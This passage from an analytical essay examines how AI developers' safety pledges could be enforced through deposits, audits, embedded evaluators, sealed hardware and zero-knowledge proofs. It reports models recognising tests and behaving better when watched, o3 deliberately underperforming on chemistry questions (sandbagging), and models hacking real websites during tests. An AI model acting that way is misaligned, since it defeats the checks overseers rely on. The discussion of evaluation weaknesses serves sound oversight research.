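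If this worked, the companies would either both hold back or both race. Neither would risk being the one that earns $1 billion, and they wouldn't need an adjudicator to collect a penalty.

But the rule would bind only chips that have the devices. A company that owned or rented enough other chips could still race alone. Each side would also have to trust devices that had been in its rival's buildings for years, and a single undiscovered flaw could free thousands of chips from the rule at once.

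The technology may be several years from use, and developers would then have to replace or retrofit the chips they already own. Deposits are more realistic for a pledge covering the next few models.

### The antitrust question

US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, which could include an agreement to delay releasing better products. A developer that adopts a waiting period on its own has not made an agreement. A public offer to wait if a rival does is riskier, because a court might treat the rival's matching pledge as acceptance.

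A good motive may not be much of a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers had to avoid competitive bidding because it would endanger public safety. The Court said that it was up to Congress to decide whether competition is desirable.

In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown and for an antitrust exemption that would let rivals coordinate it. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, responded within days that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both an exemption and new regulations, which he thought would protect them from challengers (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion, didn't name Anthropic, and noted that the president sets federal AI policy. According to Law360's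 *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption.

Some in Congress were more receptive, Gold (2026) reported that same month in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Private plaintiffs had already sued. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit alleging that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers.

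Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies may not need one, because existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

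Several of the experts suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. The process would suit a reciprocal deposit, because the companies could submit the full agreement before it took effect. They would be more likely to get a favorable letter for a short wait tied to a specific safety test than for an open-ended agreement to slow down. But a letter wouldn't stop customers from suing.

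A law requiring every developer to wait would largely avoid the problem, because the companies wouldn't be making an agreement with each other. Amodei now proposes legislation that includes speed limits on self-improving AI. In the two-company game, a law with an expected penalty above $2 billion would work like an unconditional deposit from both companies, and neither would have to trust the other to sign.

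## Why pledges about internal testing resist enforcement

Waiting periods and reciprocal deposits only work if someone can find out what happened inside a company. This is hardest to do for a pledge such as "we will stop if our tests show a dangerous capability", because the developer builds the model, chooses the tests, runs them and decides what to publish. To judge whether the developer had kept its word, an outsider would need to know five things.

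- **Which models exist.** A company can use a model for months without selling it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that appeared to be stronger than its top model, Mythos, and that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).
- **Which tests the company ran.** Two tests can give very different pictures of the same model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Model 2 was only about a month of progress ahead on a broad index of benchmarks. On a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5.
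- **How hard the testers tried.** Drawing out what a model can do, which researchers call elicitation, takes good prompts, suitable tools, many attempts and sometimes extra training. A lazy test and a thorough one can carry the same name.
- **Which results the company left out.** An omission can be tiny and still matter. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted one missing answer to a staff survey as a "no".
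- **How staff use the model.** Safeguards that protect the public may be switched off inside the company. Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. The public learned of this from Anthropic's own August report.

The developer's staff can observe all of this, but an escrow agent can verify very little of it.

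### A clean result is weak evidence

Suppose a developer honestly reports that its tests found nothing dangerous. How reassuring that is depends on how likely the tests were to find a danger if there was one.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and that the tests for this capability never raise a false alarm. If the tests would catch the capability 90 percent of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2 percent. If they would catch it half the time, a clean result lowers it only to 11 percent. If they would catch it a fifth of the time, the chance is still 17 percent, so the developer has learned almost nothing.

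An AI agent's score on a hacking test can depend heavily on how much effort the testers put in. Earlier teams had reported that agents solved 29 percent and then 72 percent of a set of school-level hacking problems. In December 2024, the nonprofit Palisade Research reached 95 percent using ordinary prompting, common tools and repeated attempts. Newer models explain some of the rise, but probably not all of it. In 2025, two Palisade researchers opened two hacking contests to anyone with an AI agent. For $7,500 in prizes, outsiders produced agents that ranked in the top 5 percent of teams at one contest and the top 10 percent at the other. A developer whose own staff had tried for a week and failed to get such results could have sincerely reported that its model was much less capable.

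A test also stops being able to show that a model lacks an ability once the model gets nearly everything right, so the developer has to rely on other evidence. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous research had reached this point by February 2026, so its finding that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research rested largely on a survey of 16 employees. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because it was so small and partly because people answer such questions badly. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests and the model's record since release. By November the problem had grown enough that the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

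The developer may not even know what happened during its tests. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only when similar events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

Another difficulty is that models can often tell a test from real use. Needham and colleagues measured this in 2025 with 1,000 transcripts. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, the best model rated the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13 percent of conversations in one automated check. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, it sometimes behaved worse.

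OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran into the same problem that month. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, such as by hiding information from users, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the training also made o3 mention more often that it might be in a test, and it behaved better when it thought it was in one. An unknown share of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

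In another of their tests, o3 came across a document stating that a model would not be deployed if it did too well at chemistry. In some runs it deliberately got questions wrong, which researchers call sandbagging. The result is awkward for if-then commitments because a published safety framework contains much the same information as that document.

By February 2026, references to tests appeared so often in Claude Opus 4.6's outputs that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of it. Anthropic argued in its August report that test recognition only partly undermines its checks for misaligned behaviour. Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine them quite a bit, and much more if the model is dangerous. He seems right that the problem is worse for dangerous models, because a harmless model has no misbehaviour to conceal when it recognises a test.

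### What poor detection does to a deposit

If an adjudicator needs all five hidden facts to establish a breach, and has an independent 72 percent chance of establishing each one, it will succeed only about 19 percent of the time, so p, the chance of forfeiture after a breach, is roughly 0.2. The evidence is also unclear enough that the developer might lose the deposit after keeping its word, so let q, the chance of this, be 0.05. As in the starting example, the developer would gain $2 billion from an early release, and each dollar tied up costs it 10 cents.

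The smallest sufficient deposit is then $2 billion divided by 0.15, or about $13.3 billion. Posting it costs the developer $1.33 billion for the use of the money and $0.67 billion for the risk of wrongful forfeiture. The total is $2 billion, the same amount the developer would gain by breaking the pledge.

| p | q | Smallest deposit ($ billion) | Cost of posting it ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
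| 0.90 | 0.02 | 2.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 40 | 6.0 |
| 0.06 | 0.05 | 200 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | No deposit is enough | – |

Anthropic could probably have paid $13.3 billion out of the $81 billion it raised in November, but it would have had little reason to. A developer should post the deposit only if being believed is worth over $2 billion more to it than it expects to lose by keeping the promise. Most sincere developers would refuse, and outsiders couldn't tell them from insincere developers who refused.

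The adjudicator could try to catch more breaches by accepting weaker evidence. Suppose this raises p to 0.5, but also raises q to 0.35 because the adjudicator now punishes many developers that did nothing wrong. The gap is still 0.15, since only better evidence widens it. The deposit is therefore still $13.3 billion, but the cost of posting it triples to $6 billion.

### The incentive not to find danger

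We have assumed so far that the developer tests honestly and that the difficulty is proving what it found. But a pledge to stop also changes what the developer wants to find. The argument has four premises.

1. A bad finding obliges the company to do something costly.
2. The company decides whether to look, how hard to look and what counts as a bad finding.
3. Outsiders can't tell a careful search that found nothing from a careless one.
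4. A company that finds nothing can carry on without breaking its word.

If all four hold, the company gains by not testing, by testing weakly, or by defining the threshold so that its model falls short. Suppose the model has a one in four chance of being dangerous and stopping would cost $2 billion. Thorough tests would catch the danger 90 percent of the time and weak ones 30 percent. The expected cost of stopping is then $450 million with thorough tests and $150 million with weak ones, so weak testing saves the company $300 million.

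A deposit can make this worse, because it enforces the pledge only by giving the developer a reason to avoid the finding that triggers it. Without a deposit, a cynical developer has nothing to fear from its own tests, since it would release the model whatever they showed. If the deposit is large enough to make it hold back the model, a bad result costs it $2 billion.

Anthropic has made a version of this argument. According to GovAI, one of the company's justifications for version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* was that crossing a threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. The argument was convenient for a company that wanted to drop the pledge, but it is also an awkward admission about the company's own earlier judgements, which makes it more believable.

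Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how a company can remove a duty by changing the threshold that triggers it, whatever its motives. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Two weeks after judging that Opus 4.6 fell short of that threshold, Anthropic removed it in version 3.0 of the policy and kept a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. GovAI notes that Anthropic also stopped promising the written explanation.

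There is an innocent explanation. The old threshold was hard to apply, and a model that could do a junior researcher's job might not have been very dangerous. Anthropic also made the change in public. But a company trying to avoid the duty would have done the same thing and given the same reasons. Mowshowitz now expects any leading developer whose model technically crosses a threshold, in a way that seems harmless, to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. (He also expects them to act on an obvious danger that the rules happen to miss.)

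The premises describe an incentive, and companies don't always follow their incentives. Staff may care whether a model is dangerous, and the developer has its own reasons to find out, since the model could damage the company first. Anthropic has published a good deal that embarrasses it, including the contractor chats. In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". But neither disclosure led to a burdensome duty, so they don't show what the company would do if one did.

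### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The third premise, that outsiders can't tell a careful search from a careless one, should be weakest when a developer lets them in. The most thorough published attempt at this so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the study and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free during the study. METR's list of what Anthropic provided, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes training metrics, computing power by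 type of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model.

This covered much of the five hidden facts. METR learned about unreleased models and when most employees could start using them, and it could ask researchers what the models were for. But Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. So it had to rely on Anthropic's scores and couldn't check how well the company had drawn out what the models could do.

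Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The main benchmark analysis gave a figure of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the speed-up.

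Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. It told METR it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check. The reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how a company made its research twice as fast would be very useful to its rivals. But a company hiding a breach would give the same reason, and outsiders couldn't tell which kind of redaction they were looking at.

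METR did win the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. These terms were better than those for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which Anthropic could have vetoed entirely, though it requested no redactions. Other companies have set similar limits. When Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic let METR test internal models earlier in the year, each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

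Access can also end. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. An adjudicator would need that figure to enforce a promise like OpenAI's 20 percent. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. An adjudicator in charge of a $13 billion deposit would need more independence than METR had, though none of this suggests that METR softened its findings.

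### A threshold nobody could rule on

METR's access exposed a gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. Anthropic's threshold was a doubling in the pace of progress. In the public version of its August risk report, the company said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

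METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, even if they had plausibly crossed the threshold. The public report understated the acceleration, mostly by leaving out uncertainty. Anthropic had warned readers that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, as SiliconANGLE reported. An adjudicator would have struggled to call the public sentence false, because the company's best estimate was below two.

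Suppose a developer had to forfeit $2 billion or more for failing to declare that its progress had doubled. An adjudicator using METR's benchmark analysis would have a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If errors in the estimate follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the adjudicator would find a doubling about 73 percent of the time when the true figure was 2.2, and about 25 percent of the time when it was 1.8. With these probabilities as p and q, deterring a breach worth $2 billion takes a deposit of about $4.2 billion, which costs $1.5 billion to post. Even this result depends on eleven weeks of access and leaves out the disagreement about how to analyse the data.

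Anthropic can meet the threshold by expecting the pace to double, even if it hasn't doubled yet. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public version of METR's assessment that the company had already met the threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later it declared that it had met the threshold, based on expected rather than observed progress. There is a good case for counting expectations, because a duty that starts only after progress has doubled may start too late, but expectations are even harder to verify than test results. Without a company's internal forecasts, outsiders can't show that it expected something in August and waited until November to admit it. METR saw some forecasts,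 and Anthropic redacted the details.

The declaration is some evidence that companies will admit to crossing a threshold, but by then admitting it had become less burdensome. Under version 3.0, GovAI explains, crossing this threshold committed Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals on its safety roadmap, but no longer required it to pause if its safeguards were behind. The declaration also appeared in a securities filing, where investors can sue over a risk that a company played down. Declaring a threshold there protects the company from lawsuits, rather than adding duties as it does under a safety framework. This may help explain why Anthropic was firmer with investors than it had been a day earlier in its system card, though the two documents also addressed slightly different questions.

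### Attaching the duty to the test

One reply is to stop tying the deposit to the test results. The developer would promise to run certain tests by a stated date, with a stated amount of effort, and to publish what it found. It would lose the deposit if it failed to run the tests, but not if the results were bad.

This makes the deposit much smaller. Suppose thorough testing costs $20 million more than a token effort. Even with the poor detection assumed above, a $133 million deposit is enough to make skimping unprofitable. If a bad result also obliged the company to stop, skimping would save it that $20 million plus the $450 million expected cost of stopping, so the deposit would have to be about $3.1 billion. Detection should be better too, since it is easier to establish that someone ran a named test than what a model can do.

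Specifying the amount of testing in a contract works well against developers skipping tests, but only partly against them testing poorly. A contract can specify 500 attempts, a list of tools and two months of work by ten people. It can't easily specify that those people are good at the job or want to succeed, so they could deliver what Hart and Moore call perfunctory performance. Under its first policy, Anthropic could tell to the day that it had finished a round of tests late, but people who had been there had to judge whether it had tried hard enough to get the best from the model. A fixed list of tests would also go out of date as models improved, and someone would need the power to replace them.

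A bad result might still bring in a regulator, alarm customers or give a plaintiff something to quote, so the developer would prefer a clean one. And if nothing else obliged it to act on a bad result, the developer could publish the finding and release the model the same day. Similarly, GovAI argues that a developer that publishes a risk report in which it calls the risk unacceptable but still justifies release won't provoke the same reaction as it would have by breaking a promise to pause.

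Under a stricter alternative, the developer must withhold a model unless its tests show that the model is safe, so a company that doesn't test can't release. But a clean result is then worth $2 billion to the developer, and the easiest way to get one is to run a test that the model is bound to pass.

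## How far auditors and technical proofs can open internal testing to outsiders

The obvious remedy is to have someone other than the developer choose the test. Outsiders would also need to know that the developer ran the test properly, on the right model, and reported everything it found. They could learn some of this from auditors, evaluators working inside the developer, hardware or cryptographic proofs, records of computing power, and staff who report wrongdoing.

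### Four levels of audit

Investors rely on company accounts that they can't inspect because an auditor has inspected them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a similar arrangement for frontier developers. Auditors would check a company's safety claims against non-public information, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. They would examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use. (Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research.)

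The proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The higher the level, the less the auditor takes on trust.

- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. Auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them and can mostly speak only about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, so they rely less on the company's statements and can assess the company as a whole. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
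- **AAL-3** removes more of the assumptions, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at this level.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

This is a problem for deposits, because a developer that breaks its pledge will usually try to hide it, and only AAL-4 is designed to rule out such concealment. At the levels available today, auditors are probably much better at catching carelessness and exaggeration than at catching lies. METR wrote in 2025 that its own review practices wouldn't withstand a developer that tried to game them.

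Brundage and colleagues want thorough audits to include access to a model's internals, its training process, how the company allocates computing power, governance records and staff. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material that auditors are not allowed to see, but they would then have to trust the summary. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as models change, so each finding should state its assumptions and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold.

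An audit could trigger a forfeiture if the parties agreed on exactly what the auditor's opinion had to confirm. For example, a developer might lose its deposit unless a named auditor confirmed by 1 June that it had run ten listed tests on every model above a stated size. The escrow agent would only have to read the opinion. But a developer with $2 billion at stake would have a strong reason to find a lenient auditor.

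### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two colleagues tested an alternative on 473 factories and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. For about half of the factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

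Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59 percent did. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show which change mattered most.

More honest auditing would greatly reduce the deposit needed to deter a breach. Under the old system, a Gujarati plant over the limit had at most a 12 percent chance of an honest report. If a developer faced the same odds, and nobody forfeited a deposit wrongly, deterring a $2 billion breach would take a deposit of about $17 billion. Cutting false passes by 80 percent would raise the chance of detection to about 82 percent and lower the deposit to $2.4 billion.

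Brundage and colleagues propose several protections for auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation from poor auditors. They also discuss the risks of having the audited company pay for the audit, and describe possible alternatives that they want explored urgently.

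A deposit offers one such alternative, because the escrow agent could choose the auditors and pay them from the interest. At 4 percent, $500 million earns $20 million a year, enough for a sizeable team. Random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy because few organisations can audit a frontier developer, though Illinois's requirement for yearly audits from 2028 may create more.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

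Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Testing a finished model also reveals little about how the company monitors its own use of AI. The argument is sound, though Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

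In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators. The first was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will try to make models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In October, Anthropic added METR and named SecureBio as another evaluator, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It was also in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

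EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices, and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it can't veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove information in agreed categories, and Anthropic decides which information belongs in them.

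That last power is significant, as METR found in November when Anthropic redacted most of its best evidence. An escrow agreement could avoid much of this problem by letting the adjudicator read the full report in confidence. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help its rivals, but it could share that information with a three-person panel bound to secrecy without giving it to them. The public would still have to trust the panel.

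METR can at least tell readers whether redacted material mattered to its conclusions. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers METR's tests at four developers, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. This gives an adjudicator a yes-or-no answer from someone who has seen the evidence. A pledge could require such a statement every quarter and a confidential hearing whenever the auditor says the redactions mattered.

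METR is funded by donations, has taken no money from AI companies, and can't accept gifts from employees of frontier developers, though it does use a significant amount of free access to their models. Accenture's independence is easier to question. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. It plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators.

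*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. The article notes that METR has admitted to strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw. METR's published work is some evidence on the other side. In May, METR found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its February conclusion about automated research, and it published both its original review and a second one covering the changes Anthropic planned to make, which a captured evaluator would have been unlikely to do. Still, an adjudicator would want better protection than the good character of METR's current staff.

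**Ending the arrangement.** A month before Anthropic announced METR's terms, Gyges also argued that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. This still seems right. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but no US law appears to require it to let METR stay.

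Developers sometimes turn outsiders away. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before. Expelling METR would be much more conspicuous, and staff, customers and investors would ask why. But a developer would be most tempted to do it when the evaluators were about to find something more damaging than the embarrassment of expelling them. A deposit could help. The developer would promise access for a fixed term, say two years, and lose the full deposit if it ended access early, as it would if it hid logs.

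### How external review compares

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separately provides for outside reviews of the company's risk reports. The table compares the terms for these reviews in version 3.4 with those for METR's embedded team.

| | Embedded evaluators | External review |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must allow it | Whenever its voluntary commitment applies | When a report covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks |
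| Who chooses the outsider | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the trust's approval |
| What the outsider sees | Internal tools, with access similar to the company's risk teams | The risk report, with only legally necessary redactions, and some answers to questions |
| Time | Continuing | Comments due within 30 days |
| What the outsider may publish | Findings, without material that Anthropic places in agreed categories | Anything except confidential information, including criticism of the redactions |

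An external reviewer mostly judges a document that the company wrote. If Anthropic left a test out of the report, the reviewer might never learn of it, whereas an embedded evaluator could find it in the logs or hear about it from a colleague. The duty to hold a review also depends on whether Anthropic judges one of its own models to be "highly capable".

The review terms are better in some respects. Nobody who conducts the review, or manages those who do, may have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there. The reviewer must also assess whether the redactions were justified and whether they affected any disagreement with the company. These rules would make sense for the embedded evaluators too.

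The policy also provides for an outside check, about once a year, of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. It is easier to make a deposit depend on this check than on any judgement about risk, because the reviewer can establish whether a report appeared on time or whether the board received it. But the check doesn't cover whether the company's conclusions were right.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests getting more decidable results from evaluators by having them verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. "We monitor our internal agents well" is hard to disprove, but a single log entry could refute "Since 1 March, every agent with access to our training code has run with monitoring switched on." The parties could make such a refutation a forfeiture condition. The developer would have to make claims worth checking, so the promisee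 should help choose them.

Outsiders with access can find problems that a company has missed, as METR did in October 2026 when it reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents.

### A test inside sealed hardware

Evaluators still have to trust the people and logs around them, but hardware can replace much of that trust for a narrower set of claims. A developer and an evaluator could use a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer whose contents the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter. The chip can also sign a statement of which program it is running, which is called attestation.

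1. They agree on a program that gives a model a test and calculates its score. Both inspect the program and record its hash.
2. The chip loads the program into the sealed area and signs a statement containing the program's hash, using a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. Both sides check the statement. The developer then sends the model's weights and the evaluator sends the questions, each encrypted so that only the sealed program can read them.
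4. The program runs the test. The chip signs a result that contains the score and the hashes of the weights and questions.
5. Anyone with the manufacturer's public key can check the signature.

The evaluator tests the model without ever seeing its weights or revealing the questions to the developer. This is very useful for a test on biological weapons, where the questions may be dangerous and the weights are worth stealing. It also keeps the developer from preparing its model for the test, as long as the evaluator writes new questions each time.

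Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype of this kind with an openly available Llama model and described it in *Attestable Audits* (2025). The same year, Marcin Chrapek and colleagues found that language models processed 4 to 8 percent less text per second in the sealed mode of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. At that rate, a test that normally takes $1,000 of computing would cost less than $1,100.

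The weak point is the hardware. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from supposedly sealed servers. An attacker with those keys could forge the signed statements. The attack requires physical access to the server, which most criminals lack but a developer that owns the data centre has. The test should therefore run on machines that an independent operator controls. The developer would then have to send its most valuable file, encrypted, to the operator's site, where the same attack could expose it.

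### A mathematical proof of what a model answered

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. A developer can use one to prove that a model's weights produced a particular answer to a particular question, without revealing the weights or requiring anyone to trust a chip.

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which works much like the hashes described earlier.
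2. The evaluator sends the questions.
3. The developer runs the model and, for each answer, calculates a proof that the committed weights produced it.
4. The evaluator checks the proofs, which takes far less work than running the model.
5. To prove a score while keeping the answers secret, the developer extends the proof to cover the marking and the adding up.

To let anyone check a huge calculation without repeating it, many of these systems turn it into a claim that two polynomials are identical. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points. If the checker picks one point at random from a billion billion, a false claim survives with a probability of at most one in a quadrillion. The developer has to fix its calculation before it learns which point the checker will use, so it can't prepare for the check. Real systems add steps to hide the weights and to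 make the proof work without the two sides having to interact.

Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. In 2025, zkGPT took just under 25 seconds to prove a run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the prototype can handle 110 tokens (roughly, word fragments) a second for a Llama model with 400 billion parameters on a single H100 GPU.

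At that speed, a test of 500 questions with 2,000 tokens each would take about two and a half hours to prove on one chip. A harder test, in which an agent uses a billion tokens on long tasks, would take 105 days on one chip or about a day on 105 chips. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the normal cost, so the $1,000 test would cost up to $95,000. That is too much for everyday use but tiny compared with a deposit of hundreds of millions of dollars. A frontier model may be more expensive to prove than the Llama model, but probably not by enough to change this.

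FlashProve covers a model's responses but not the score they receive. An evaluator who can see the answers can mark them directly, but otherwise the proof also has to cover the marking program. Tests of agents are harder to prove because the model may browse a website or run commands on another computer, and a proof of its responses wouldn't show that those outside systems behaved as the developer described.

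### What a perfect proof leaves out

If the developer proved that the model with a given hash scored 12 percent on a named hacking test, an escrow agent could act on the proof automatically. The chance of a mistaken ruling would be close to zero, as long as the only question was whether that model got that score on that test.

But the model might have scored 70 percent with better tools and twenty attempts at each task. A proof can be valid even if the test was not thorough or the model recognised it and deliberately did badly, because the proof shows only that the answers came from the right weights. The evaluator can choose the tools and the number of attempts, but choosing them well takes skill. Good elicitation also often means adjusting the method after watching the model fail, which is difficult when the model is sealed off from the evaluator.

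The developer may also have a stronger model that it never committed to. Testing one model can't rule this out, and it can't show that the developer reported every test.

If a developer had to prove that its public responses came from the weights it tested, customers could detect if it had tested a weakened model and released a stronger one. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify rules that slow AI development. These proofs would work best for released models, because outsiders don't receive the answers that an internal model gives to staff.

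To stop the developer from skipping the test, the agreement should make it forfeit the deposit unless it supplies a valid proof of a safe score by a stated date. An outsider would still have to set the test.

### Counting the computing power

To find a model that a company hasn't disclosed, outsiders can look for the computing power that trained it. Yonadav Shavit described a system for this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Inspectors would keep a register of chips. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, and the developer would supply a training record that explained the fingerprints. By repeating small parts of the training, inspectors could check that the record was genuine. (The rule-enforcing devices that might bind two rivals could also keep these records.)

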